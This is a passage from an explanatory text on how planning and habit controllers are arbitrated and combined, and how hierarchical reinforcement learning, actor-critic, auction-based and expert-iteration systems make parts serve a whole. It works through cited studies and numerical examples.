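Planning itself brings in more points, since simulations that varied only the weight on planning showed the same relationship between planning and score. The correlation in people could still partly reflect attentiveness, because attentive people may both plan more and score better. Why people planned more in the redesigned task is less clear. Kool and colleagues point out that the task's negative payoffs or reliable spaceships might have triggered planning regardless of its benefit.

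*Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes a 2017 follow-up that makes that explanation less likely. The researchers multiplied the rewards by five on some trials and announced this at the start of the trial. Players of the redesigned task planned more when the stakes were high, while players of the original task did not. A tendency to think harder when more money is at stake would have increased planning in both tasks.

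The result is also a problem for arbitration by uncertainty, since larger prizes don't make either controller more accurate. The time-cost rule could explain it if the value of information grew with the announced stakes. But the rule assumes that planning reveals the true values, so it would probably predict more planning in the original task as well. The findings fit better with the idea that people learn from experience how much reward planning brings in a particular task.

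### Blending instead of switching

A system can combine planning and habit instead of choosing between them. The usual analysis of the two-step task takes a weighted average of the two controllers' values, with weight w on planning and 1 − w on habit. The lever in the earlier example has a stored value of 10, but its food is now worthless, and the chain next to it is worth 4. The lever's blended value is 10 × (1 − w), so a system that picks the highest value keeps pressing the lever as long as w is below 0.6.

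With three or more options, blending the values from habit and planning can produce a choice that neither controller would make alone. Suppose habit values three restaurants at 10, 0 and 7, while planning values them at 0, 10 and 7. An equal mixture gives 5, 5 and 7, so the system chooses the third restaurant.

Some models continually adjust how much weight the planner and the model-free learner each get. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty proposed a model in 2014 that sets the weight by how reliable each has recently been. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* (2024) uses the same approach, and estimates the planner's reliability from its errors in predicting the next situation and the model-free learner's from its errors in predicting reward.

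The controllers can also work together on a single decision. A planner can search a few steps ahead and use stored values for everything beyond, much as Shannon's chess program scores the positions at the end of its search. This saves time, but outdated values can then cause errors in planning as well as in habit. In another arrangement, called Dyna, the planner generates imaginary experiences that the model-free learner uses to update its values. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) notes that if this training works well enough, the planner may not need to take control.

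*A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* (Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues, 2024) describes a model without an arbitrator, in which a preference for each possible response builds up over time and the first to reach a threshold wins. Each preference starts at a level set by habit and then changes according to the system's goals. At each step, the system considers one goal, such as food or rest, and the preference for each response rises according to how well that response serves the goal. The system considers more important goals more often. Habits grow through repetition alone, as in the theory of Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig.

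A simplified example shows how a habit can win against current goals. Suppose the threshold is 10. Each time the animal considers food, pressing gains 2 points, and each time it considers rest, resting gains 1. The food has been devalued, so it comes up in only a tenth of the steps. An animal without a habit starts both responses at 0 and ends up pressing less than 1% of the time. A strong habit that starts pressing at 9 raises this to about 65%, because a single stray thought of food is now enough. (The full model also includes competition between responses and a gradual decay of preferences.)

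Zhang and colleagues reproduced the main patterns of choice and response time in three tasks: the standard devaluation test, a version with two rewarded responses, and a task in which the correct response reverses. In their model, a habit speeds up responses gradually, whereas the time-cost rule produces sudden jumps between slow and fast responses. But arbitration models had already explained behavior in the same three tasks, so the simulations do not show which account is right. The evidence that habits set the starting point is also mostly indirect and comes from experiments in which people judge the direction of moving dots.

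Brain research gives some support to the idea of a separate arbitrator. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex tracks the reliability signals in Lee and colleagues' model. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control* (2013), Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues found that disrupting a nearby region on the right side made people's choices more model-free. This is weaker evidence, because the disruption may have impaired the planner rather than the arbitrator.

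Obsessive–compulsive disorder may involve a fault in the mechanism that chooses between planning and habit. In *Impairment of arbitration between model-based and model-free reinforcement learning*, Ruan, Seger and colleagues (2023) compared 30 patients with healthy people in a coin-collecting game. On trials where only one colour of coin counted and planning worked best, the patients relied more on model-free choices. On trials where every coin counted and a steady habit was enough, they switched between strategies more often than healthy people with few obsessive traits. A weak planner could explain the first result, but the second is harder to explain that way. All the patients were taking medication, so the difference may not be due to the disorder alone.

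### The regress of deliberation

Arbitration takes time too. In the example with actions A and B, two seconds of planning subtract 0.2 and add an expected 0.4, for a net gain of 0.2. If the system first spent three seconds working out whether to plan, that would subtract another 0.3, and acting from habit would have been better. The system could first estimate whether those three seconds were worthwhile, but that estimate would take time as well, and so on without end. Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw (2015), in *Deciding How To Decide*, describe this as a problem of infinite regress.

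Keramati and colleagues reply that their calculation is quick because it is a single formula and the habit system already stores all the numbers the formula needs. Kool and colleagues object in a 2018 review that this is still the kind of demanding, explicit calculation that arbitration is supposed to avoid.

The usual answer is a cheap rule that the system has learned in advance and applies without further thought. Boureau and colleagues suggest a rough one:

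net benefit of control ≈ controllability − average reward

Controllability is how much better the best available action is than a typical one. If all actions lead to much the same result, planning gains little. If the average reward is high, time spent planning means missing out on more reward. A brain could keep running estimates of controllability and average reward and use them to decide when to plan in many different tasks. This rule is crude, though, and ignores actions whose benefits come later, such as training an employee who is currently performing badly.

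Kool and colleagues propose that people learn a value for each controller by trial and error, in the same way that a model-free learner values actions. One could write this as

C ← C + α(r − k − C)

where C is the stored value of using a controller in a certain kind of task, k is the cost of the effort, and r and α are again the reward and the learning rate. In the redesigned spaceship task, pure planning earns about 0.67 points more per trial than no planning, so this rule would favour planning as long as the effort costs less than that. In the original task, even a tiny cost would favour habit.

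Such a rule stops the regress in practice because nothing has to evaluate it before it runs. Whether it is rational to stop there is a separate question. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* describes two strategies philosophers have used. One relaxes the standards of rationality for agents with limited abilities, and the other judges behaviour by the quality of the deliberation that produced it.

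Like any habit, a learned switch adjusts slowly. If planning has rarely been worthwhile in some situation, the system will keep acting from habit there for a while after that changes.

### Arbitration and the goal of the whole

Daw and colleagues emphasise that both controllers in their model pursue the same end. Each estimates which action will bring the most reward, and the arbitrator picks the estimate that seems more accurate. Which controller acts makes little difference to the outcome when the two agree, but when they disagree, the system-level goal depends on what the arbitrator bases its choice on.

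The 2018 review gives the example of someone who has agreed to buy toilet paper on the way home from work. Habit would take them straight home, while planning would take them to the shop. If the choice between the two depends only on how familiar the situation is, the driver goes straight home on the usual road but remembers the shop when roadworks force a detour. The driver's goal then seems to depend on the route.

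A switch that responds only to speed has a similar effect. In the example based on Zhang and colleagues' model, the animal with a strong habit pressed for the devalued food about 65% of the time. With longer to decide, at a threshold of 20 instead of 10, it presses about 3% of the time. Its habit and goals are the same in both cases, but it appears to work for the food when hurried and to prefer rest when it has more time.

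If the switch responds to consequences, the prospect of getting home without toilet paper can bring in the planner on any road, and the driver reaches the shop. But most of the rules above respond to consequences the system has already experienced. Asking the driver to stop at the shop doesn't change the stored variances or the learned controller values. These change after the driver has come home without the toilet paper, perhaps several times. A sign that something is different can bring in the planner sooner, as when an unexpected meal made Bouton's rats sensitive to devaluation again.

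## How a goal is passed down to subroutines

When a driver remembers to buy toilet paper and decides to stop at the shop, that decision triggers practised routines for changing lanes, parking and paying. The driver does not plan each turn of the steering wheel, and the routines contain nothing about toilet paper. One controller delegates part of the task to another and resumes when it finishes, rather than competing with it to choose the next action. Hierarchical reinforcement learning studies systems that learn and act in this way. Its central difficulty is that the whole system can do badly even when each subroutine does its own job perfectly.

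### Options

In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) call a subroutine an option and define it by three parts. The initiation set lists the states in which the option can start. The policy gives an action for each state while the option is running. The termination condition gives the probability that the option stops in each state it reaches. A robot's docking option, for example, might start whenever the charger is in sight, steer towards it, and stop when the robot has docked or lost sight of the charger. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step, so a system can compare "turn left" with "go to the charger" on the same scale.

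An upper-level policy picks an option, lets it run, and picks again when it stops. Options take different amounts of time, so the comparison has to allow for delay:

Q(s, o) = E[r + γᵏ × max Q(s′, o′)]

Here s is the state in which option o starts, s′ is the state in which it stops, and k is the number of steps in between. r is the reward collected on the way, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The last term is the value of the best option available at s′, and E stands for the average over the possible outcomes.

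Suppose γ is 0.9 and there is no reward on the way. An option that takes three steps to reach a doorway worth 0.8 has a value of 0.9³ × 0.8, or about 0.58. An option that takes one step to reach a doorway worth 0.6 has a value of 0.54, so the longer one is better.

Sutton and colleagues tried this in a grid of four rooms joined by hallways. They gave the system eight ready-made options, each leading from anywhere in a room to one of its two hallways. The planning method spread correct values outwards from the goal in rounds. After two rounds with single moves, only the cells within two moves of the goal had useful values. With the hallway options, every cell had a useful value after two rounds when the goal was itself in a hallway.

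When the goal was in the middle of a room, the hallway options alone could not produce a complete plan, because they led only to hallways. Adding the single moves solved this, and the values were close to correct everywhere by the fourth round. In general, a planner that accurately predicts what its options do will find the best behaviour those options allow, which may still be worse than the best behaviour possible.

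### The nearest door

Even if the subroutines are suitable, the whole system can still perform poorly because of how each subroutine's success is measured. Suppose a robot in a room has to reach a goal outside, and each step carries a penalty of 1. An upper level calls a subroutine whose task is to leave the room as quickly as possible.

| | Left door | Right door |
|---|---|---|
| Steps to the door | 2 | 4 |
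| Steps from the door to the goal | 9 | 3 |
| Cost that the subroutine counts | 2 | 4 |
| Cost of the whole trip | 11 | 7 |

The subroutine goes through the left door, and the trip takes 11 steps instead of 7. More training will not help, because the subroutine already does its own task as well as possible.

Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000) uses a similar maze to separate two standards. A system is recursively optimal if each subroutine is the best for its own subtask, given how the subroutines below it behave. It is hierarchically optimal if the whole earns as much reward as any policy that fits the hierarchy. The robot that leaves by the left door meets only the first standard. According to Dietterich, earlier researchers had not noticed the problem because each of their subtasks had only one possible end state, like a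 room with one door, where leaving quickly is always right.

The fix is to add the distance remaining beyond each exit to the distance to that exit. The subroutine then computes 2 + 9 = 11 for the left door and 4 + 3 = 7 for the right, so it goes right. The same two remaining distances, 9 and 3, work from anywhere in the room. For a robot one step from the left door and seven steps from the right, the totals are 1 + 9 = 10 and 7 + 3 = 10, so it could use either.

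Dietterich's learning method, MAXQ, shows where such charges could come from. It splits the value of calling a subroutine into the reward expected while the subroutine runs and the reward expected afterwards, until the calling routine finishes. In his example, a taxi must drive one step to a passenger, pick the passenger up, drive seven steps and let the passenger out. Each action gives a reward of −1, and the delivery adds 20. The "get the passenger" subroutine is worth −2, and what follows is worth 20 − 8 = 12, so the whole trip is worth 10. In the two-door room, the calling routine can likewise learn that 9 steps follow the left door and 3 follow the right. In the basic method, this information stays in the calling routine.

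A routine that only leaves rooms quickly is useful for any errand, and it is much faster to learn because it can ignore everything outside the room. Passing the goal down through exit charges ties the routine to one destination. If the goal moves so that 3 steps follow the left door and 9 follow the right, a robot with the old charges still takes the right door and walks 13 steps, while the simple routine would take the left door and need only 5.

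One way around this is to give the subroutine the destination as an input, so that it can learn a separate choice of exit for each one. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) points out that a designer using MAXQ can do this for some subtasks and leave others general. Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin proposed another method in 1995. It starts with guessed values for the exits, works out the resulting behaviour, and uses the values it finds as the next guesses. This converges on hierarchically optimal behaviour, but Dietterich notes that the repeated calculations can take as long as solving the problem without a hierarchy.

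Badly chosen ending conditions for subtasks can make a robot loop forever, not just take a longer route. Dietterich describes a version of his maze in which the subtask for the second room ends when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. From most places in that room, a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back into the first room, whose subroutine sends it into the second again. Every subroutine call in this loop counts as a success. Counting only the goal as a success in the second room removes the loop.

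Correct charges can also go out of date while a subroutine is running. Suppose the robot has taken two of its four steps to the right door when a gate closes behind that door. The left door is now four steps back, with 9 more steps beyond it, so turning round would take 4 + 9 = 13 steps. Finishing the subroutine first would take 2 steps to the right door, 6 back across the room and the same 9 beyond the left door, or 17 in total. Sutton and colleagues proved that a system that compares continuing with switching at every step, and interrupts a subroutine when switching has the higher value, does at least as well as one that always finishes its subroutines, and often better. The upper level then needs values for states in the middle of a subroutine as well as at its end, and learning these takes additional experience.

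### Managers and workers

The upper level can also control a subroutine by choosing what to reward it for. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Dayan and Hinton built a maze-solving system with several levels of "managers", each of which learned its own action values. The top manager was responsible for the whole maze, the next level for quarters of it, the level below for quarters of those, and so on down to the lowest level, which was the only one that moved through the maze. A manager could order the level below to move to the neighbouring area in the north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal within the current area.

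The system followed two principles. Under reward hiding, a manager rewards the worker below it for carrying out an order, whether or not this helps the manager with its own task. If the order is to go east but the goal lies to the west, the worker earns a reward for going east and nothing for going west and reaching the goal. Under information hiding, a worker has no access to the reason for an order, and a manager has no access to the details of how the worker carries it out.

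Rewarding the worker for going east when ordered, even when the trip is useless, teaches it what "east" means. It also lets the low levels become competent before the system has ever found the goal. If only the goal brought a reward, the worker in the example would learn to respond to "east" by going west, and the order would become useless to the manager. For the same reason, a manager updated its values only when the levels below had done what it ordered. Otherwise it would credit an order with results that came from disobeying it.

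In a 32-by-32 maze, the feudal system was slower than ordinary reinforcement learning at first, because many of its early actions did not carry out the higher levels' commands, but it later overtook the ordinary learner. When Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, the feudal system again started slowly because it had to learn to stop searching the old location. It already knew how to get around the maze, though, and soon explored more efficiently. Dayan and Hinton had made little effort to tune either system, so the size of the advantage means little. Later feudal systems built from neural networks divide the work in the same way: an upper level sets goals at a slower pace, and the level below determines how to achieve them.

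The arrangement has drawbacks that follow from its two principles. A worker has to learn to carry out every order it might receive, including orders that are never useful. An obedient worker also carries out a mistaken order as competently as a good one, so every correction has to come from above, and the managers may not have enough information to make it. For example, an order to go south can have two acceptable end points in the neighbouring area. If one is much further from the goal, the worker faces the two-door problem, and its manager may be unable to specify the better door. In Dayan and Hinton's maze, the trained system still went north from one square where south would have been better, which they attributed to how they had divided the space. They warn that hiding too much detail from the upper levels can even make a task insoluble.

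In all three designs, people supplied much of the structure. Dietterich relied on the programmer to define the subtasks. Sutton and colleagues could train an option to reach a given subgoal but left open where subgoals come from. Dayan and Hinton's managers learned which orders to give but chose them from a fixed list.

### Plans made of habits

People may also have a hierarchy in which a planner calls on habits. *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits* (Dezfouli and Balleine, 2013) proposes that a habit is a chain of actions fused into a single unit. For example, choosing a restaurant across the road triggers the habit of walking to the crossing, looking left and crossing. The planner evaluates the outcome of the whole chain but not the steps inside it. Once the chain has started, each action follows the last without waiting for feedback.

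This account offers another explanation for the mixed results of the two-step task, in which people seem to combine planning with model-free learning. Suppose someone presses the left key, then the right key, and wins. A planner that treats "left, then right" as one unit will value that sequence more highly and tend to repeat it, even if the left key led to a screen that it rarely produces. The repeated left press then looks model-free, although it didn't come from a stored value for that press alone.

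The two explanations make different predictions about the second press. Dezfouli and Balleine had 15 people each complete 270 trials of a version of the task that used the same two keys at both stages. The first press led to its usual slot machine 70% of the time and to the other one otherwise, and the second press played the machine. When a person reached a different machine from the one on the previous trial, they had a reason to repeat the second press from that trial only if they were running through a sequence rather than deciding afresh at each stage.

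People tended to repeat the second press on a different machine if they had won on the previous trial and had also repeated the first press. A win without a repeated first press had no reliable effect, so they had not come to prefer one key on every machine. They were also faster when they completed a rewarded sequence than when they broke it off. The tendency to repeat appeared only in trials where the second press came within about 0.44 seconds. A statistical comparison strongly favoured models with sequences over models that arbitrate at each stage.

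Running a sequence without checking the situation partway through reduces reward. Suppose the usual machine comes up 70% of the time. The right key wins 70% of the time on that machine but only 20% on the other, where the left key wins 70%. Someone who checks which machine came up before pressing the second key wins 70% of the time, while someone who always runs "left, then right" wins 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 20% = 55%. The sequence may still be worth using if it saves enough time. A planner can also try to stop a sequence that no longer fits the situation, much as an upper level interrupts an option, but it has to do so before the sequence ends.

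The experiment shows that sequences affect choices, but not that they account for all habits. Dezfouli and Balleine acknowledge that a model-free process might choose the sequence. Studies using further modified versions of the two-step task have since found planning over whole sequences alongside model-free control of single actions.

*Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* (Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues, 2023) examined what happens when a learned sequence and a goal call for different actions. The 100 participants had 600 milliseconds to press the key that matched a target in one of four boxes. In half of the blocks, the targets followed a repeating pattern of 12 positions that participants were not told about. Two of the boxes paid out on 80% of correct presses and two on 20%, and participants knew which were better. On about 15%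 of trials, two targets appeared and participants could choose either one. The table shows how often they chose the better box when the two had different payout rates.

| | First day | Second day |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence led to the better box | 85.5% | 90.7% |
| No repeating sequence | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| Sequence led to the worse box | 75.0% | 68.1% |

With practice, the sequence helped more when it agreed with the goal and hurt more when it did not. The people who had sped up most on the repeating pattern also showed the largest difference between the two cases. Even so, when the sequence pointed to the worse box, they chose the better one about two-thirds of the time, so the sequence biased their choices but did not fully determine them.

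The bias depended on how good the boxes were. People followed the sequence 64% of the time when both boxes were poor, but only 50% of the time, which is chance, when both were good. A simple tendency to continue the sequence should have appeared in both cases. The experiment also did not test a longer deadline, so it cannot show how much of the conflict was due to time pressure. Because the targets prompted every press, it tested how sequences interfere with a choice, rather than whether a planner selects them.

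### Habits that choose the goal

The hierarchy can also be reversed, with habit at the top and planning below it. *Habitual control of goal selection in humans* (Cushman and Morris, 2015) proposes that people often choose a goal by habit and then plan how to reach it. Someone who goes to the same café every morning will work out a new route when a road is closed, without asking whether the café is still worth visiting. Choosing the goal by habit saves the effort of comparing every possible goal and reserves planning for the part of the task where circumstances change most. But it also means that the person can keep planning routes to a café whose coffee has become bad.

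Suppose someone aims for a blue screen, lands on a green one by chance, and wins. The proposal predicts that the reward will strengthen the choice of goal, so the person will be more likely to aim for blue again, even when that means pressing a new button that usually leads to blue. A model-free learner would have learned nothing that favors the new button, and a full planner would aim for green. Cushman and Morris report that people do select goals by habit in a task with several stages.

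Balleine and Dezfouli's model, based on their experiments on revived actions in rats, combines the two arrangements. Habit narrows the options, but the animal can still reject an action that leads to something it no longer wants.

### Plans that end in habits

A short search that relies on stored values for everything beyond it can be written as an equation. With one step of planning, the value of an action is

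Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R + γ × max Q_habit(s′, a′)]

Here P is the probability of each next state, R is the reward for reaching it, and Q_habit is the stored value of an action in that state. In the two-step task, where left usually leads to the blue screen, suppose the best stored values are 0.6 for blue and 0.2 for green. With no immediate reward and γ = 1, left is worth 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48, and right is worth 0.32. If the prize then moves beyond the green screen, the planner still goes left until the stored values are updated to reflect the move.

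Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, looked for this kind of planning in a three-stage task. Participants made two choices in a row, and each choice had a common result (70%) and a rare one (30%). They then arrived at one of four end states, only one of which held a point. The point stayed in the same place for about five trials on average before it moved. The depth of planning determines what a person should do with the first choice after winning:

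| Results of the two choices | Plans both steps | Plans one step, then uses habit | Uses habit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, common | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common, rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, common | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

A full planner aims for the end state where the point was. Two rare results cancel out, so repeating the first choice is the best way to get there. A one-step planner aims for the middle state it passed through and ignores what happened afterwards.

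One group of 15 people had two seconds for each choice, and another group of 15 had 0.7 seconds. In both groups, a mixture of full and one-step planning, without pure habit, best explained the first choices. The hurried group relied more on one-step planning. At the second choice, where only one step remained, the estimated weight on habit was 0.59 in the hurried group and 0.37 in the other. People who planned less deeply at the first choice also tended to rely more on habit at the second.

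The groups were small, and not every comparison fit the pattern. After trials without a win, the sign of one-step planning was no stronger in the hurried group. Still, the pattern is hard to explain with a switch that simply assigns each choice to either a planner or a habit. It also differs from the prediction of habitual goal selection that people repeat the first choice after any win. Keramati and colleagues conclude that the theory of Cushman and Morris cannot explain their data, but people may well select goals by habit in other tasks.

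### What each level has to know

In a plan that ends in habit, the stored values serve the same purpose as the charges on the two doors. A process that looks only a short way ahead uses them to judge how good each stopping place is. If these values are correct and the subroutine has every action it needs, the choice that is best for the subroutine is also best for the whole system.

The values can be rough. The route through the right door is 11 − 7 = 4 steps shorter, so the robot still chooses it if the estimated difference between the two remaining distances is wrong by up to 3 steps. Values of 6 and 3 would lead to the same choice as 9 and 3. The subroutine needs no information about what the goal is or why the robot is going there. But it does need a definition of success that excludes useless endings, or the robot may loop between rooms, and a way to receive a new order when a gate closes.

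The upper level can supply good charges only if it learns where each subroutine ended and how many steps the trip took. If it records only that the robot left the room, and the robot has used each door half the time, it will estimate the remaining distance as 6 steps for both doors, the average of 9 and 3. The charges are then equal, so the subroutine compares 8 with 10 and goes back to using the left door. Like the managers in Dayan and Hinton's system, the upper level also has to track whether the subroutine followed its order, so that it doesn't credit the order for a good result that came from a mistake.

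## How learning brings separate parts to serve one end

In the two-door room, an upper level supplied the values that the subroutine needed to serve the whole trip. Learning can also make parts work together when none of them controls the others. Each part improves on its own measure, and the whole gets better at something the part's measure leaves out.

### An actor and a critic

An actor-critic learner has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the reward each action will bring. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out that neither part maximises reward. The critic minimises its prediction error, and it could do this perfectly even if every reward were very low. The actor maximises the critic's prediction, whether or not it is right.

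For a task with a single choice, the critic can use the same rule as the model-free learner with the lever and the chain:

q(a) ← q(a) + α(r − q(a))

Here q(a) is the predicted reward for the chosen action a, and r and α are again the reward and the learning rate. If there are only two actions, A and B, the actor needs to store just one number, the probability p of choosing A. A simple rule for the actor is

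p ← p + β(q(A) − q(B))

where β sets how fast the actor changes and p stays between 0 and 1. This rule raises the average prediction for the actor's choices, because it shifts probability towards the action with the higher prediction. The reward r appears only in the critic's rule.

Suppose A always pays 1 and B always pays 3. Both predictions start at 0, α is 0.5 and β is 0.1. One possible run goes like this:

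| Trial | Action | Reward | q(A) | q(B) | Chance of choosing A next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 55% |
| 2 | B | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 45% |
| 3 | A | 1 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 37.5% |
| 4 | B | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 | 22.5% |
| 5 | B | 3 | 0.75 | 2.63 | 3.75% |

If the sixth action is also B, p reaches 0 and the system chooses B from then on. The pair has found the better action, although the actor received no reward and the critic chose no actions. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in an idealised one-step case, one can treat such a pair as a single agent that maximises reward.

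The arrangement fails when the critic is wrong about an action that the actor seldom tries. In about 9% of runs of the example, the system chooses A on all of the first six trials. By then p has reached 1, so the system never tries B. The critic's prediction for A, 0.98, is almost exactly right, and the actor always picks the action with the higher prediction. Both parts do their jobs well, but together they earn 1 per trial instead of 3, and more training will not help.

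Trying an action usually corrects a prediction that is too high. If the critic starts by predicting 5 for both actions, one try of A lowers its prediction for A to 3, and the actor shifts towards B. A designer can avoid the trap by starting with high predictions. The designer can also make the actor choose each action at least 5% of the time, but the system then keeps losing 2 points on about one trial in twenty. High predictions are more dangerous when the system learns from a fixed record of past trials. It cannot test them, so the actor may settle on an action only because the critic overrates it.

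In a task with several steps, the critic adds its prediction for the next step to the immediate reward, so early actions get credit for good results later. A market can pass credit back in a similar way, through payments between components.

### Paying for the right to act

John Holland's bucket brigade, published in 1985, was an early learning system of this kind. Its components bid for the right to act on the current state, as *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik et al., 2020) describes. The winner paid its bid to the previous winner, acted, and collected the next winner's bid. A component could therefore profit from creating a useful state even if the reward came much later.

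Eric Baum's Hayek system of 1996 added new components and removed those that had run out of money. Baum observed that a component's ideal bid is the total future reward expected if it acts now and the system chooses well afterwards. If every component bids this amount, the highest bidder is always the best choice for the whole system.

In a bucket brigade, however, a component can gain by bidding less than acting is worth to it. Suppose acting is worth 13 to one component and its only rival bids 9. The winner pays its own bid, so the component does best to bid just over 9. The previous winner then receives about 9 for producing a state worth 13. If this happens at every step, the components that act early get far too little credit.

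Chang and colleagues instead use a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A component's bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays. If acting is worth 13 to a component, bidding 13 avoids two mistakes: a bid of 10 would lose to a rival bid of 11 and miss a profit of 2, while a bid of 16 would beat a rival bid of 15 and make a loss of 2.

In the two-door room, suppose reaching the goal brings a reward of 20 and each step still subtracts 1. The system has two copies of a component that walks to the left door and two copies of one that walks to the right door. The trip through the left door is worth 20 − 11 = 9 and the trip through the right door 20 − 7 = 13, so the copies bid 9, 9, 13 and 13. One of the right-door copies wins and pays the second-highest bid, which is its twin's 13.

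The winning right-door component spends 4 on its steps to the door. There, a component that walks to the goal bids 20 − 3 = 17 for the next turn and pays this to the right-door component, which breaks even (17 − 4 − 13 = 0). At the left door, the next bid would have been only 20 − 9 = 11. These bids depend on how far the goal is from each door, which is the information the room-leaving subroutine lacked.

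The copies keep the amount the winner pays equal to the amount the previous winner receives. Without a copy, the right-door component would pay only 9, the left-door component's bid, while the previous winner would still receive the winning bid of 13. The right-door component could bid 100 and still pay 9, and the previous winner would receive 100 for reaching a room worth 13. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

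They proved that, with at least two copies of every component, bidding the true values is a Nash equilibrium: no component can gain by changing its bid while all the others bid their true values. The result assumes that each component maximises its own profit, and it does not guarantee that components will learn to bid this way.

Bad equilibria are also possible. Suppose acting is worth 1 to one component and 2 to another, but the first bids 100 and the second bids 0. The first wins, pays nothing and gains 1. The second could win only by bidding more than 100, and would then pay 100 for something worth 2. Neither has a reason to change its bid, so the worse action continues. Chang and colleagues use the copies to add competition, which makes such outcomes less likely during training.

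In one experiment, the system had to move right along a row of six positions to reach a reward at the end. Systems without copies of their components failed to learn the best behaviour. Even with copies, the component for moving left came to outbid the one for moving right when the previous winner received the highest bid but the new winner paid only the second-highest. The most efficient learner had copies and used the second-highest bid for both payments.

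Another experiment used three ready-made subroutines, one for opening a door and two for reaching different goals. When the experimenters moved the reward from one goal to the other, the market adapted faster than a single learner choosing among the same subroutines. Chang and colleagues suggest this is because each component learns from its own payments, so less of the system has to change. In both experiments, though, the components' actions were fixed in advance and only their bids could improve.

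### Search and intuition that train each other

A planner and a heuristic can also improve each other directly. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) call their version "expert iteration" in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. A neural network gives a probability for each possible move without looking ahead, while a search simulates many continuations before choosing a move. The network learns its heuristics from the search, whereas Shannon's chess program combined search with heuristics that people had to write.

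In each round of training, the network first plays against itself to produce a set of positions. The search then analyses each position, guided by the network's suggestions, and usually finds better moves than the network would alone. The network trains to imitate these results, and the improved network guides the search in the next round. Because the positions come from the network's own games, the search can correct mistakes that the network actually makes.

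The search runs 10,000 simulated games per move and gives more of them to moves that have done well so far. The network influences this process by adding a bonus to each move's score:

bonus = w × π(a) / (n(a) + 1)

Here π(a) is the probability the network gives move a, n(a) is the number of simulations that have already tried it, and w is a weight, which Anthony and colleagues set at 100. If the network gives a move a probability of 0.5, its bonus is 50 before any simulation has tried it and 0.05 after 999 have. A move's average result lies between 0 and 1, so the network largely determines which moves the search tries first, and the simulated results matter more later.

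The network learns to predict what share of the simulations each move received. If the search gives 5,100 simulations to one move and 4,900 to another, the targets are 51% and 49%, and the network is penalized only slightly for preferring the second. If it were trained only on the search's final choice, the second move would count as completely wrong. Networks trained in these two ways were almost equally good at predicting that choice, but the one trained on shares was about 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win about 57% of games against the other.

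Anthony and colleagues tested the method on a small Hex board. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The table shows how often the first player in each pairing won.

| First player | Opponent | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Network without search | The plain search it had learned to imitate | 54% |
| Search guided by that network | Plain search | 97% |
| Plain search with twice as many simulations | Plain search | 56% |
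| Final system, with search | MoHex 1.0, a champion program, with equal simulations | 75% |
| Final system, with search | MoHex 1.0 with ten times as many simulations | 59% |

The first three results come from before the main training loop. Imitation alone had made the network about as strong as the search it copied, and the network and search together were far stronger than either alone. The loop then improved both, until later networks without search comfortably beat earlier players that used search.

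DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, also presented in 2017, used an independently developed version of the method. According to Anthony and colleagues, its training used roughly 100,000 times as much computation as that of their Hex player. Like the Hex player, it learned without examples of human play and beat the previous best program at its game, which was an earlier version of AlphaGo.

Anthony and colleagues compare the network to human intuition and the search to deliberate reasoning. The results don't depend on this analogy, and *Learning to Play* (2026) cautions that no one knows how similar such programs are to human thought. The designers of these programs built in the search, although training can produce a planner inside a network without anyone designing one.

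During imitation, the network is trained to match the search. Winning affects it only through the simulated games, so the network can also learn the search's mistakes. If the search overlooks a strong move, the network learns to give that move a low probability, which makes the next search less likely to examine it. To reduce this risk, the Hex program tries every move at least once in each search. AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the network's suggestions, and during training it adopts a new version only if it beats the old one.

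The simulations also have to follow the same rules as the real task. This is easy in Hex, where the program has the exact rules. If the model of the world were faulty, the search could find plans that work only in the model, and the network would learn to imitate them.

### Parts with no common reward

The actor-critic pair, the market and the game players all depend on a reward or a result that belongs to the whole task. Watson, Mills and Buckley, in *Global Adaptation in Networks of Selfish Components*, study a network that has no such signal. Each part is in one of two states, +1 or −1. A positive connection between two parts is satisfied when their states match, and a negative connection is satisfied when they differ. Part i chooses the state that gives it the higher utility:

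uᵢ = Σ ωᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

Here sᵢ is the state of part i, sⱼ is the state of another part, and ωᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between them. The sum runs over all the other parts.

When each part does what is best for itself, the whole network can get stuck in a poor arrangement. One of Watson and colleagues' networks has 100 parts in 20 groups of five. Connections have a strength of 1 within a group and 0.01 between groups. Suppose the parts in one group are all at +1 and all other parts are at −1. Each part in the odd group gets 4 from its four neighbours and loses 95 × 0.01 = 0.95 through its other connections, which leaves 3.05. If it switched alone, it would get −3.05. If all five switched together, each would get 4.95, but no part can make the others switch. The network has more than a million such stable arrangements, and only two, all +1 and all −1, are the best possible.

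The connections also change, but much more slowly than the states:

ωᵢⱼ ← ωᵢⱼ + r sᵢ sⱼ

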